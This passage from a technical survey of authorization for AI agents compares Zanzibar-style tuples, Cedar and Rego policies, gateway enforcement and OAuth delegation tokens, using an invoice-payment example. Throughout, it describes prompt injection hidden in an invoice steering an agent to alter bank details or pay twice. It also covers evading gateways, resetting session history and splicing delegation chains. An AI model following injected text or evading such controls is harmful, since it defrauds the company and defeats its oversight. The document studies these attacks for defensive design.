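Google's figures for Zanzibar work out to about 168 checks for each write. The invoice task, by contrast, needs one write request to create its tuples, one to delete them, and perhaps two checks in between. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes systems derived from Zanzibar as excellent for large, fairly static sets of relationships. It proposes using them for an agent's basic permissions and handling the delegation for each run in a separate component.

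The number of writes is unlikely to be a problem for most companies. A million invoice tasks a day would average about 23 write requests a second, around a thousandth of Google's peak. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) of Huawei timed writes and permission checks in OpenFGA, running it on one computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and using artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. Each write recorded which user had delegated to an agent, which session the agent was running in and which resources that session covered. In data sets of up to 786,000 tuples, the median write took between 4.5 and 9.4 milliseconds, and the median check took less than 7.

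Adding agents made the median check at most 32% slower, but in the largest data sets the average check took more than twice as long because a minority of checks became very slow. Writes may have caused part of that slowdown, since the version without agents handled only checks. Ibrahim and Li timed the writes that add tuples but not the deletions that a task also needs.

Reading current data will probably slow the system more than writing the permissions. At Google, only about one check in a hundred needed data less than ten seconds old, and those checks often had to contact a distant server. An agent usually starts using its permissions within seconds of the host writing them. If a check uses outdated data, it refuses a legitimate payment at the start of the task and may allow a forbidden one after the task ends. A company with a single local database can read current data every time, but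 one that operates across several regions would lose much of the speed that makes the design attractive.

### Who may write the tuples

An agent that could write tuples could give itself any permission, so a different component has to write them. Ibrahim and Li propose a "relations writer", which verifies access or delegation tokens before it adds or removes tuples. Zagidulin and Caballero point out that in capability systems based on signed certificates, a holder can instead delegate by signing a new certificate, without contacting a central store. Writing tuples centrally is slower, but it gives the company one place to see and cancel every task.

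Something must also choose which tuples to write, and in Auth0's example a language model does. Auth0 concedes that the model can choose badly, and the later check can enforce only the tuples it finds. Auth0 therefore claims too much when it argues that this check provides the security boundary however the tuples came about. If Maria attaches Larch's invoice to her request and the planning model reads the hidden text, it may include the tool for editing supplier records, and every later check will allow its use. To prevent this, the planning model should see Maria's own words and the list of tools, but not the invoice. The host can find the identifiers for Larch and invoice 4417 in the company's records. When a name can't be matched, Auth0 recommends asking the user to be more specific instead of granting broader access.

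The system must also confirm that Maria has permission to pay the invoice herself. OpenFGA leaves this to the application as a separate check. Ibrahim and Li build it into the rule, so an agent gets access to a resource only if it has an active session covering that resource and a chain of delegations leads to the agent from a user who has the same access. They prove that their rules never give an agent access otherwise.

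The proof can rely on the access of a user other than the one the agent is currently working for. If Alice can view a folder and Bob can't, an agent with delegations from both could use Alice's access during Bob's task if it had a session that covered the folder. To prevent this, each session would have to record which user it serves, and the check would have to follow the chain from that user alone.

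## Cedar and Open Policy Agent: rules checked on every tool call

A relationship tuple can record that task 83 may pay invoice 4417, but the account number and amount go unchecked unless someone adds a condition. A *policy engine* mainly evaluates such conditions. It runs outside the agent and returns an allow or deny decision for each request based on written rules, which applies attribute-based access control to every tool call. Two prominent open-source policy engines are Cedar, which AWS developed, and Open Policy Agent (OPA), a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF).

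### Deciding and enforcing

A policy engine only makes the decision. Another component, the enforcement point, has to stop each request, ask the engine and act on the answer. CNCF's *OPA security self-assessment* describes this split as a goal of the project: services send OPA a query and enforce whatever decision it returns. For an agent's payment, the steps are:

1. The agent's host sends the tool call to a gateway, a program that sits between agents and tools.
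2. The gateway sends the engine a description of the call, including who is making it and with what arguments.
3. The engine evaluates its rules and returns allow or deny.
4. The gateway forwards the call to the finance system or returns a refusal to the agent.

The alternative is to write the checks into the finance system's own code. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) gives three objections: a programmer can easily drop a "not" from a long chain of conditions, an auditor has to read the program to learn who may do what, and every permission change requires a software change. Separating the checks from the code has its own risk, because even correct decisions don't protect the finance system if requests can reach it without passing through the gateway.

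### Invoice 4417 as a Cedar rule

A Cedar request has four parts: the principal, the action, the resource and the context, which is a record of any other facts about the request, such as the time or the tool's arguments. A rule starts with "permit" or "forbid", says which principals, actions and resources it covers, and can add conditions. When Maria asks for the payment, the host could write this rule:

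```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"payables",
  action == Action::"CreatePayment",
  resource == Invoice::"4417"
)
when {
  context.task == "83" &&
  context.account == "LARCH-ACCOUNT" &&
  context.amount == 48000
};
```

"LARCH-ACCOUNT" stands for the account number in Larch's supplier record, and the amount is in cents. A similar rule would let the agent read the invoice. The host deletes both rules when the task ends.

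Cedar allows a request if

P ≠ ∅ ∧ F = ∅

where P is the set of permit rules that are true for the request, F is the set of forbid rules that are true for it, and ∅ is the empty set. A request that matches no rule therefore fails, and a single matching forbid rule overrides any number of permits. A company could use one forbid rule to block payments to suppliers under investigation, whatever permissions individual tasks have. It could stop a misbehaving agent in the same way.

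These rules prevent two of the three misuses. No rule permits the agent to edit Larch's supplier record, so Cedar denies that request by default. It also denies a payment to another account because the account number doesn't match. But a second payment of 480 euros to Larch is identical to the first, so Cedar allows it too.

One matching permit is enough to allow a tool call, whichever task the host wrote it for. Without a condition on the task number, the agent could therefore use a permission meant for another open task, as in Auth0's example.

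Cedar still separates naming a resource from having the right to use it, the same separation that led Tymshare's compiler to misuse its permissions. The request names an account, and the engine looks for a rule that covers it. Exact conditions in the rules limit the damage, though, because a confused agent can make only the payments that someone has already approved.

### Errors, and proofs about rules

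A company can give Cedar a schema, which lists the kinds of principal and resource, the attributes each has, and the actions that apply to them. A validator then checks every rule against the schema. If someone misspells an attribute such as "amount", the validator reports the mistake before the rule goes into use.

If a rule causes an error during evaluation, Cedar treats it as neither true nor false and leaves it out of the decision. Leaving out a permit is inconvenient but safe, because the agent only loses an action it needed, whereas leaving out a forbid removes the prohibition.

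The validator doesn't catch every such error. Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* reports that Cedar's validation failed to catch arithmetic overflow in testing. Overflow happens when a result is too large for the computer to store. Suppose a company forbids any payment that would bring the day's total above 50,000 euros. An extremely large amount would make the addition overflow, so the forbid rule would not apply. The finance system would probably reject such a payment anyway, but putting the limit in the permit rule is safer because an error there leads to a refusal.

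Cedar's most distinctive feature is symbolic analysis. It translates two sets of rules, A and B, into logical formulas and asks a solver whether

∃q: A(q) ≠ B(q)

that is, whether there is any request q on which the two sets give different answers. If there isn't, the sets are equivalent for every possible request, which no amount of testing could establish. If there is, the solver produces an example.

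AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* uses a discount rule to show why analyzing policy changes can be useful. The rule gives a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited-edition products. Someone then adds a condition, so that limited-edition products rule out the discount only on orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old rule refused, even though the longer rule looks stricter. The analysis reports that the new version is more permissive.

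To make such proofs possible, Cutler and colleagues left general loops out of the language. The solver also needs the constraint that two groups can't each contain the other, or it will produce impossible counterexamples. But stating this constraint for every conceivable group makes the problem undecidable, meaning that no procedure can always settle it, so they stated it only for the finitely many groups and other entities that a rule mentions. Translating and comparing the rules took an average of 75 milliseconds in three sample applications. They also used the proof checker Lean to prove that a request is denied if any forbid rule is true or no permit rule is.

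### The same rule in Rego

OPA's language, Rego, is based on Datalog, a logic language for querying data. OPA works with two kinds of document. The input document describes the current request, and the data document contains facts that the company has stored beforehand. The invoice rule could be:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
  grant := data.grants[input.task]
  input.agent == "payables"
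  input.action == "CreatePayment"
  input.invoice == grant.invoice
  input.account == grant.account
  input.amount == grant.amount
}
```

Under task 83, the data document would list the invoice number, Larch's account and the amount. One rule then covers every payment task, and the host adds or removes data instead of writing new rules. Cedar can work similarly if the host stores the approved payee and amount as attributes. Cedar also has templates, which are rules with blanks, but the blanks can stand only for the principal and the resource, not for an account number or an amount.

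Rego has no built-in concept of permission. "Allow" is a name chosen by the policy author, and the gateway has to query it by name. Without the first line, a request that matches nothing produces no value instead of "false", and the gateway has to treat that as a refusal. Missing facts can also cause trouble when a rule contains a negative. A rule that allows payment if "not input.supplier_blocked" will allow it when the host omits that field.

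In return, Rego can express much more. Policy writers can define their own hierarchies and ways of resolving conflicts, search data with recursive rules, and return structured results instead of a yes or no. A rule can also make network requests, for example to check with another system whether an invoice is still unpaid.

This freedom makes rules harder to analyze. Cutler and colleagues point out that the equivalence of Datalog programs is undecidable, so a tool that compares Rego policies as thoroughly as Cedar's would be difficult to build. A rule that makes network requests may also return different decisions for the same authorization request. CNCF (2025) warns that an attacker who can get a malicious rule into OPA could use network requests to send out the company's credentials. CNCF's *OPA Joint Security Assessment* found that Rego takes some effort to learn and can be confusing.

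Cedar was also 43 to 81 times faster than Rego and 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA in tests by Cutler and colleagues, who all worked at AWS at the time. The sample applications relied on groups within groups, which Rego handles slowly because the policy author has to program the search. The difference in speed matters little for invoices, because an agent's model takes seconds to choose its next step, and Rego's median time in the test of a document-sharing application was at most 0.7 milliseconds.

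### What the security comparisons found

In 2024 AWS hired the security firm Trail of Bits to compare Cedar, Rego and OpenFGA. According to Teleport, the firm looked for threats common to policy languages and for features that reduce them, but produced only a written threat model. Another security firm, Doyensec, then wrote 27 test cases based partly on that work. Teleport paid for the tests, which also covered its own engine.

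| Engine | Tests that applied | Failures | Results that Doyensec predicted without running the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rego | 25 | 18 | 7 |
| OpenFGA | 23 | 6 | 9 |
| Cedar | 21 | 4 | 9 |

Teleport discourages using the results to rank the engines, with good reason. Three of Cedar's four failures are predictions. Some timing tests look unreliable, since Rego failed one with 1,000 sets but passed with 10,000 and 100,000. Several tests also penalize Rego for having a feature, such as network requests, that the other languages lack.

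Rego failed the tests on missing values, including the one on negatives. Doyensec predicted that an error would disable a forbid rule in Cedar. A company could prevent both problems by requiring a complete set of facts with every request and writing its most important limits as conditions for permission.

### AgentCore Policy: a gateway in front of the tools

AWS uses Cedar to control agents in its AgentCore Policy service. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (AWS, 2025) announced the preview on 2 December 2025. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) announced the service's general availability in thirteen AWS regions on 3 March 2026.

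The agent reaches its tools through a gateway, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Once an administrator attaches a set of rules, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. The service generates the Cedar schema from the tools' descriptions, so the validator can detect rules that refer to nonexistent tools or arguments. Administrators can write the rules themselves or describe them in English for a language model to translate. They can also run some rules in a mode that logs decisions without enforcing them.

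In AWS's examples, the resource in a rule is the gateway. The invoice number would therefore be a tool argument, which the rule would check in its conditions along with the account and the amount.

When the agent requests a list of tools, the gateway also leaves out any that the rules would refuse whatever the arguments. The invoice agent's list would omit the tool for editing supplier records but include the payment tool, because the rules allow some payments.

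Hiding tools that an agent isn't allowed to use is more useful for keeping an honest agent from wasting time on calls that will fail than for security. AWS argues that an agent can't try to use a tool it doesn't know exists, but hidden text in an invoice could supply the tool's name. The check at the gateway would still block the call.

### Calls that bypass the gateway

AgentCore Policy covers only the traffic that goes through its gateway. AWS acknowledges in its guidance that putting a gateway in front of an agent is useful only if nobody can bypass it. If the invoice agent can run commands on its host and finds a password for the finance system there, it can send the payment directly, without Cedar checking the request. The gateway should therefore hold that password, and the finance system should accept payments only from the gateway.

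Some traffic bypasses a gateway unintentionally. Lyzr, which sells agent software, says this can happen when an agent passes work to another agent, searches an internal database, or uses an MCP tool running as a program on the same machine. Such a tool may not use the network at all.

Checking the tool call also doesn't cover what the tool does next. A tool called "process invoice" might make a payment, update a supplier's details and send an email, but the engine evaluates only the initial call. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that check elsewhere, for example by intercepting a browser's web requests or confining the whole program that runs a tool. These can catch actions that a check on tool calls misses, but someone has to write the company's rules in terms of web addresses and files instead of invoices and payees.

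AWS offers something similar for scripts. Its *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a language whose scripts can access the machine only through a fixed set of operations, each of which a Cedar policy must permit. A policy could then let an agent's script read a log file without letting it delete the file.

### The second payment

Cedar keeps no record of past requests and always returns the same answer for the same request, rules and stored facts. This makes decisions easy to reproduce in an audit, and the symbolic analysis depends on it. It also means Cedar can't detect a second payment unless something else records the first.

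One solution is to supply a counter as part of the context. The rule would then require

context.payments_made == 0

and the host would send the number of payments already made for invoice 4417. The gateway can do this itself, because AgentCore lets a company run its own code on each request before the Cedar check. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows such code adding context to a request. But the counter has the same weakness as in OpenFGA: two requests that arrive together may both carry a count of zero.

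Another option is to record each grant as spent. When the host allows the payment, it could delete task 83 from Rego's data document or delete the Cedar rule. It has to allow the payment and delete the grant in one indivisible step, or a second request could get through in between. OPA makes this harder because it is designed to run as a separate copy beside each service, with the data in that copy's memory, so a grant deleted from one copy may still work in another. It would be better to keep the grants in a single database and have the gateway claim each one only once, as with Santos-Grueiro's single-use reservations.

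In the summer of 2026, AWS released a third option, Dogwood, a language that adds history to Cedar. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that its rules can check whether something happened within a period, how often it happened, or the total of a series of amounts. Dogwood computes the answer from a log of the agent's calls and adds it to the context before Cedar makes the decision. This works like the counter above, except that the policy engine maintains it.

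As with OpenFGA's limit on calls, whether a limit holds depends on which events the rule counts. In an AWS example reported by InfoQ, an agent with a $5,000 transfer limit requests three $2,000 transfers at once. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third.

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that limits each approval to one transfer. It allows a transfer if none has completed since the latest approval. The rule checks only completed transfers, so two requests sent together would both pass. The example also uses an account-balance lookup to represent the approval. The agent can make that call itself, so hidden text could cause it to check the balance again and then pay again. A real system would need an approval that only a person, or a service outside the agent's control, can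 give.

For invoice 4417, a better rule would refuse the payment if the log contains more than one payment request for that invoice, counting the current one. This blocks the duplicate even while the first payment is still in progress. If the first payment fails, someone would have to check with the bank and approve a new attempt.

AgentCore applies such rules within a session, a series of calls with the same identifier, and the caller chooses the identifier. An agent that started a new session would have a clean history. AWS therefore warns that a limit of this kind is not a security control against a determined caller. The host can assign the identifier instead and keep it out of the agent's hands, but a session can also end for innocent reasons, such as a crash. AWS's *Temporal policies* lists other limits:

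- A condition can look back at most 24 hours, so it would miss an invoice that Larch sends again the following week.
- A policy engine can have 25 rules that use history, and adding or changing one ends all its open sessions that rely on them. A company can't write a new one for every invoice.
- The rules don't control requests between a gateway and agents in another AWS account or region.

Rules that use history also can't be checked with Cedar's symbolic analysis, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. The oldest protection against double payment is probably the hardest to evade. The finance system permanently records which invoices it has paid, across all agents, sessions and employees, and blocks any second payment.

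### Who supplies the facts

A condition on a tool's arguments works only if the agent can't control both values being compared. AWS distinguishes between facts from the caller's signed token, which the model can't alter, and the tool's arguments, which the model writes. The invoice rule uses both.

| Fact | Who supplies it | What hidden text could do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | Signed token | Nothing |
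| Task number | Host | Nothing, unless the host lets the agent choose it |
| Approved account and amount | Host, from the company's records | Nothing during the task, but an earlier attack could have changed the records |
| Requested account and amount | Model | Change them, in which case the comparison fails |
| Reason for the payment, if a rule asked for one | Model | Give whatever reason the rule requires |

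AWS's own article contains an example of the easy mistake described in the last row. One of its rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. The system supplies the current time, but the model fills in the order date as an argument. An agent could enter last week's date for a year-old order, and the rule would not apply. AWS's statement that late refunds "will also be denied" is true only if something else checks the date. The gateway could look up the order and add the real date to the context.

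Zhou and Zhang point out that information can influence an agent's decisions without giving it any authority. Larch's invoice is a legitimate source for the amount Larch says it is owed, and a trusted supplier directory can show which account belongs to Larch, but neither authorizes the payment.

Dogwood can enforce part of this distinction. Another of AWS's examples allows a transfer only to an account that a lookup returned earlier in the session, so a transfer to an account number that appears only in an invoice file would be rejected. One such rule covers every supplier, but it is weaker than naming Larch's account, because the hidden text could tell the agent to look up and pay a different supplier, including an attacker who had managed to register as one.

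### Enforcing the wrong rule

The main argument for these checks is that an attacker can't override them by manipulating the model. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, point out that instructions in a prompt share the model's context with the attacker's text, whereas a policy engine evaluates its rules outside that context. Their system also blocks the agent's actions if the engine fails. AWS argues that companies should treat the model as untrusted because nobody can guarantee its behaviour in advance. A company doesn't have to predict what the invoice agent will do if the rules ensure that the agent can pay only Larch, and only 480 euros.

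This argument is convincing for actions that go through the gateway. But the check doesn't cover what the agent tells people, so an agent that fails to pay Larch could still tell Maria it had paid. The company also has to write the right rule. Cedar's security documentation makes users responsible for that, and Cedar's developers responsible for evaluating the rules correctly.

The analysis tools can detect some bad rules, such as one that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum, or a forbid rule that cancels out a permit. They can't detect when a consistent rule doesn't fit the company's needs. For example, "The agent may pay any registered supplier up to 500 euros" is clear, valid and free of contradictions. But if an attacker uses hidden text to make the agent pay 500 euros to any registered supplier, the rule allows it, however often the agent repeats the payment. The rule is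 an *over-grant*, meaning it gives the task a permission it doesn't need.

Rules can also be too narrow. If Larch offers a 2% discount for prompt payment, the agent should pay 470.40 euros, but a rule that requires exactly 480 will block that payment. This is an *under-grant*, which withholds something the task needs. Changing the condition to "at most 480" allows the discounted payment, but it also allows the agent to underpay Larch by any amount. Mondl and colleagues report from field testing that developers may turn the protection off entirely when rules are too narrow.

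AWS hopes that readable rules will help, since non-programmers who understand the business can check them. An accounts manager could probably read the invoice rule and notice that it doesn't account for discounts. But many readers would also have approved the change that gave discounts on limited editions. The analysis could show them that the new rule allowed more orders, but they would still have needed to know whether the company wanted to discount those products.

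## Token exchange: an agent acting on behalf of a user

Every Cedar rule applies to some principal. When Maria asks an agent to pay invoice 4417, the principal could be Maria, the agent or both, depending on which credential the agent presents. That credential also determines whose permissions the finance system checks and whose name appears in its log.

### Whose credential the agent presents

The simplest arrangement is *impersonation*, in which the agent presents a token that identifies only Maria. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines it as giving one party another's rights within some context, so that a service receiving the token cannot tell the two apart. The token can still have a narrow scope or a short life, but an agent that reuses the token from Maria's login can do whatever that token allows. South (2025) warns in *Identity Management for Agentic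 AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, that services often log an agent's calls as if the user had made them. If someone changes Larch's bank details at 10:05, the log shows Maria's name, and an investigator can't tell whether she or the agent made the change.

An agent can instead have its own account, usually called a service account. The finance system then checks the agent's permissions and logs the agent's name, but not who asked for the payment. An intern who isn't allowed to pay invoices could get one paid by asking the agent. Many companies don't give each agent its own account. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures from an industry source showing that 21.9% of organizations treat agents as principals in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are secrets that several programs use. A log of calls made with a shared key may not show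 which agent acted.

A third possibility is that the agent runs on its maker's credentials. Suppose Tom, a developer, builds the invoice agent and connects it to the finance system with his own login. Everyone who uses the agent then acts with Tom's permissions, and the log records their actions as his, even when he wasn't involved. The agent's permissions grow with his if he is promoted, and if he leaves, the company must either break the agent or keep a former employee's account open.

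A *delegation token* names both the user and the agent acting for that user.

| Credential | Permissions the finance system checks | Name in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's own token | Maria's, within the token's scope | Maria |
| The agent's service account | The agent's | The agent |
| Tom's login | Tom's | Tom |
| Delegation token | Maria's, the agent's or some combination, depending on the system's rule | Maria and the agent |

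### Trading two tokens for one

Most web services issue access tokens under a standard called OAuth 2.0. Jones and colleagues extended it with a way to trade tokens, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 8693 in 2020. For invoice 4417, the exchange could go as follows:

1. Maria logs in, and the agent's host obtains a token that identifies her. This is the *subject token*.
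2. The host obtains a token that identifies the agent, called the *actor token*.
3. The host sends both to the authorization server, the service that issues tokens. It also names the service where it will use the new token (the *audience*) and the permissions it wants (the *scope*).
4. The server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Maria. Her token may help by including a "may_act" field that names the agent.
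5. The server issues a new token, which the agent presents to the finance system.

The fields of a token are called claims. The main ones in the new token would be:

```
{
  "aud": "finance-system",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "payables-agent" }
}
```

The "sub" claim identifies the subject, Maria, and "act" identifies the actor, the agent. If the host leaves out the actor token, the exchange in Jones and colleagues' example produces impersonation, because the new token identifies only the user. RFC 8693 makes the actor token, audience, scope and may_act optional, so a company can follow the standard and still issue broad tokens that don't identify the agent. The may_act claim identifies who may act for Maria but doesn't limit what they may do.

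A host that names several services in one exchange can also get more than it intended. It is asking for

A × S

where A is the set of audiences, S is the set of scopes, and × means every pairing of the two. Suppose the agent needs to read from the document store and write to the finance system. If it requests both services and both scopes together, it is also asking to write to the document store and read from the finance system. Two separate exchanges avoid this.

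The new token has no lasting link to the tokens exchanged for it. If Maria logs out or an administrator cancels her token, the payment token can keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to cancel it. A short lifetime reduces this risk, and one token in Jones and colleagues' examples lasts a minute. They warn that if the server doesn't authenticate whoever requests an exchange, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

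### A token pair in production

Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026), in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*, describe a gateway that one company runs in front of dozens of tool servers. When an agent works for an employee, it uses a pair of tokens:

| | AT1 | AT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | The agent's own application | The gateway |
| Subject | The employee | The employee |
| Actor | Not yet named | The agent |

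The agent exchanges AT1 for AT2 at the company's login service, which adds the agent's name to AT2. Tool servers behind the gateway check the signature, audience and expiry of the tokens the gateway passes on.

According to Kumar and colleagues, the most common misconfiguration is setting the login service to expect the gateway as the audience of AT1. Administrators do this because the agent is going to the gateway, but AT1's audience is the agent's own application, and the gateway becomes the audience only in AT2. The exchange therefore rejects valid tokens. Kumar and colleagues don't report what teams do next, but some might be tempted to turn off the audience check. The login service might then accept a token that Maria had given to an unrelated application, such as one for ordering lunch, and exchange it for one that gives access to the company's tools.

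Naming both the agent and the user made audits easier. When security reviewers asked what every agent had done for every user in the previous month, one query to the gateway's log was enough to answer them. The paper describes practical experience and reports no error counts or attack tests, so it is better evidence that companies can run delegation tokens at scale than that the tokens prevent misuse.

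### Wrong audiences and combined permissions

Delegation tokens can still lead to a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler, in several ways. One is that a service may accept a token meant for another service. Suppose the agent also holds a token for Maria's calendar. The calendar service receives that token with every request, so an attacker who controls the service can copy the token and send it to the finance system. The finance system should reject the token because its audience is the calendar service. If the finance system checks only the signature and the name, it treats the attacker's request as Maria's.

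Another opening is the rule for combining two sets of permissions. The safe rule is

E = U ∩ A ∩ S

where E is what the agent can do with the token, U is the user's permissions, A is the agent's and S is the token's scope. Suppose Maria has 60 permissions, the agent has 40, and 25 of these are the same. The intersection gives the agent 25 permissions before the scope narrows them further. A service that used the union would give it 75. The union can also defeat separation of duty: if the agent may create payments and Maria may approve them, a single agent could do both.

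Many systems apply neither rule. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* takes the intersection of permissions across the whole delegation chain, but notes that existing policy engines typically check only the most recent caller. A finance system with such an engine would check the agent's permissions but not Maria's, so the intern could still get an invoice paid.

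In Kumar and colleagues' gateway, the agent inherits the employee's role and can never exceed it, so an intern can't use the agent to get more access than an intern's role allows. But if the finance director used the same agent, it would inherit the director's role at the gateway, and something else would have to limit it. RFC 8693 doesn't settle what that limit should be. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) recommends that services handling sensitive requests check the user and agent as a pair, but leaves each company to decide which pairs to allow.

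The intersection is sometimes too strict. A sales employee without access to the ledger may reasonably ask an agent whether the company has paid an invoice. In such cases, the gateway checks that the user is entitled to use a service account, lets the user act through it, and logs both names. This works well if the account can only look up payment status, but an account with all 40 accounts-payable permissions gives them all to anyone entitled to use it.

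### Invoice 4417 passes through two agents

Companies often have one agent, the orchestrator, plan a task and other agents carry out its parts. Surapani and colleagues describe how a restriction on the task can be lost when the orchestrator delegates. In their example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the orchestrator passes to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through.

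Suppose Maria asks an orchestrator to get invoice 4417 paid, and the orchestrator hands the job to a payment agent. Earlier that morning, she had asked the orchestrator to update some supplier records, so its token still includes permission to change them.

| | Orchestrator's token | Payment agent's token, if nobody narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maria | Maria |
| Actor | Orchestrator | Payment agent, with the orchestrator nested inside |
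| Scope | Read invoices, create payments, edit suppliers | Read invoices, create payments, edit suppliers |

The payment agent obtains its token by trading in the orchestrator's. The new "act" claim would be:

```
"act": {
  "sub": "payment-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
}
```

The outermost name is the current actor, and earlier actors are nested inside it. This gives an accurate and complete record of which agents took part, but it doesn't stop the payment agent from editing supplier records. If the agent follows instructions hidden in Larch's invoice, it can still change Larch's bank details.

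Recording the delegation chain doesn't narrow permissions because the nested entries contain only identities. RFC 8693 also forbids services to use earlier actors in access decisions, so adding the orchestrator's name doesn't reduce the payment agent's permissions. The standard also doesn't require the new scope to fit inside the old one. The authorization server may enforce this, but the finance system can't confirm that it did. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that the last service sees the final scope without knowing whether each step narrowed or widened it.

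The record could also be false. According to *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an attacker with two or more genuine delegation tokens could combine parts of their histories into a chain that never happened, because the individual steps are not protected separately. The server's signature shows only that the server issued the finished token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and validating the chain. These would make the record more trustworthy, but a payment agent with a verified history can still have too many permissions.

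### Permissions that can only shrink

Gallo's proof-of-continuity applies the missing rule that, at every step in a request, each agent's permissions must be a subset of the previous agent's. For invoice 4417, the orchestrator should pass on only the permission to make the payment, and the payment agent could then never regain permission to edit suppliers.

An authorization server can enforce the rule at each exchange. Liu and colleagues add a list of delegation records to the token, one for each step. The server signs each record, which can include the scope or policy that applied at that step. That scope or policy must be no wider than the previous one. If the delegating agent also signs the record, a compromised server can't widen the recorded scope unnoticed, and the agent can't later deny having delegated the work. The server can also pause the process and ask the user to approve a new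 agent.

The drawback is that every handover needs a call to the server. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, avoids this by letting agents narrow tokens themselves:

1. An issuer signs a root token for the orchestrator. It lists the tools the orchestrator may use, the allowed arguments, an expiry time and how many further handovers may take place.
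2. The orchestrator signs a narrower token for the payment agent, tied to the payment agent's cryptographic key.
3. The payment agent presents the whole chain with its request, and proves that it holds the key.
4. The component guarding the finance system verifies every signature, starting from the issuer's public key. It confirms that no token is wider than its parent and that the request fits the last one.

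The check in step 4 needs no contact with the issuer. Other proposals share this approach. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) would limit scope, magnitude and time at each step, and *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also lets one client pass a restricted token to another. The idea is older than AI agents. Two existing token formats, macaroons and Biscuit, already let holders narrow a token offline. But Asor objects in *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026) that anyone who verifies a macaroon needs the secret used to create it, and that Biscuit uses a format outside the IETF's standards.

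In a mailing-list reply to Niyikiza, Neil (2026) also pointed out that the wider parent tokens remain valid after an agent derives a narrower one. The payment agent receives those parents as part of the chain, so Neil asked what would prevent it from sending one back to the orchestrator. Niyikiza's design requires an agent to prove that it holds the key for the last token in the chain, which should stop the payment agent from using the root token at the finance system. An orchestrator that accepted a returned token without this proof would still be vulnerable.

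The rule is also harder to apply than it seems, because a program can't always compare two sets of permissions. It can easily determine that "at most 480 euros" fits inside "at most 500 euros". But Otsuka and colleagues point out that services have no shared vocabulary for scopes, so a program can't tell whether one company's "payments.write" is narrower than another's "finance.manage". Niyikiza allows only argument limits that software can compare by their structure.

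These OAuth proposals are all drafts by individuals or small groups, and none has become a standard. Such drafts expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tests a related system in which infrastructure outside the model calculates the permissions at each step. The new agent can use only the resources, actions and kinds of data that both the previous agent's permissions and its own role allow. Prohibitions accumulate, so a later agent can't remove one. The system also blocks dangerous combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an external message.

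To test the system without depending on a model's judgement, Muruaga inserted a known attack call after the agent's first legitimate tool call. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking, data theft succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the system and in none with it. In other tests, limiting the agent to a declared task reduced destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. It also lowered the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

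Those results are encouraging for the system as a whole but provide less evidence about narrowing permissions at each handover. The data-theft result depends on refusing combinations of actions, and the reductions in the other attacks came from the declared task. Muruaga tested the delegation rule separately, in 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps. The system also relies on other software to check arguments, so it would not distinguish a payment to Larch from one to someone else.

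### Putting the payee in the token

A scope is a short label such as "payments:create", with no room for a payee or an amount. *Rich Authorization Requests*, another extension of OAuth, lets a host ask for permission in a structured form:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "invoice_payment",
  "invoice": "4417",
  "account": "LARCH-ACCOUNT",
  "amount": "480.00",
  "currency": "EUR"
}]
```

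The company defines the type and its fields. The authorization server includes the approved details in the token, and the finance system compares them with the payment request. This addresses the threat of an agent whose permission is valid but too broad. The limits are the same as in the Cedar rule, but they are in the token, so the finance system doesn't have to look them up.

As with the Cedar rule, the account number must come from the company's supplier records, not from the invoice. Asking Maria to approve the details helps only if she notices that the account isn't Larch's.

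Rich Authorization Requests make a permission more precise, but Niyikiza notes that they don't define how an agent can narrow a token for another agent, or how a service can check a chain of such tokens. The draft therefore uses the Rich Authorization Requests format for its limits on tools and arguments, and adds rules for passing tokens on.

### Tying the token to a key

An ordinary access token is a *bearer* token, which works for anyone who has it. DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, binds it to a key in four steps:

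1. The agent's host creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. When the host requests a token, it proves that it holds the private key, and the server puts a fingerprint of the matching public key in the token.
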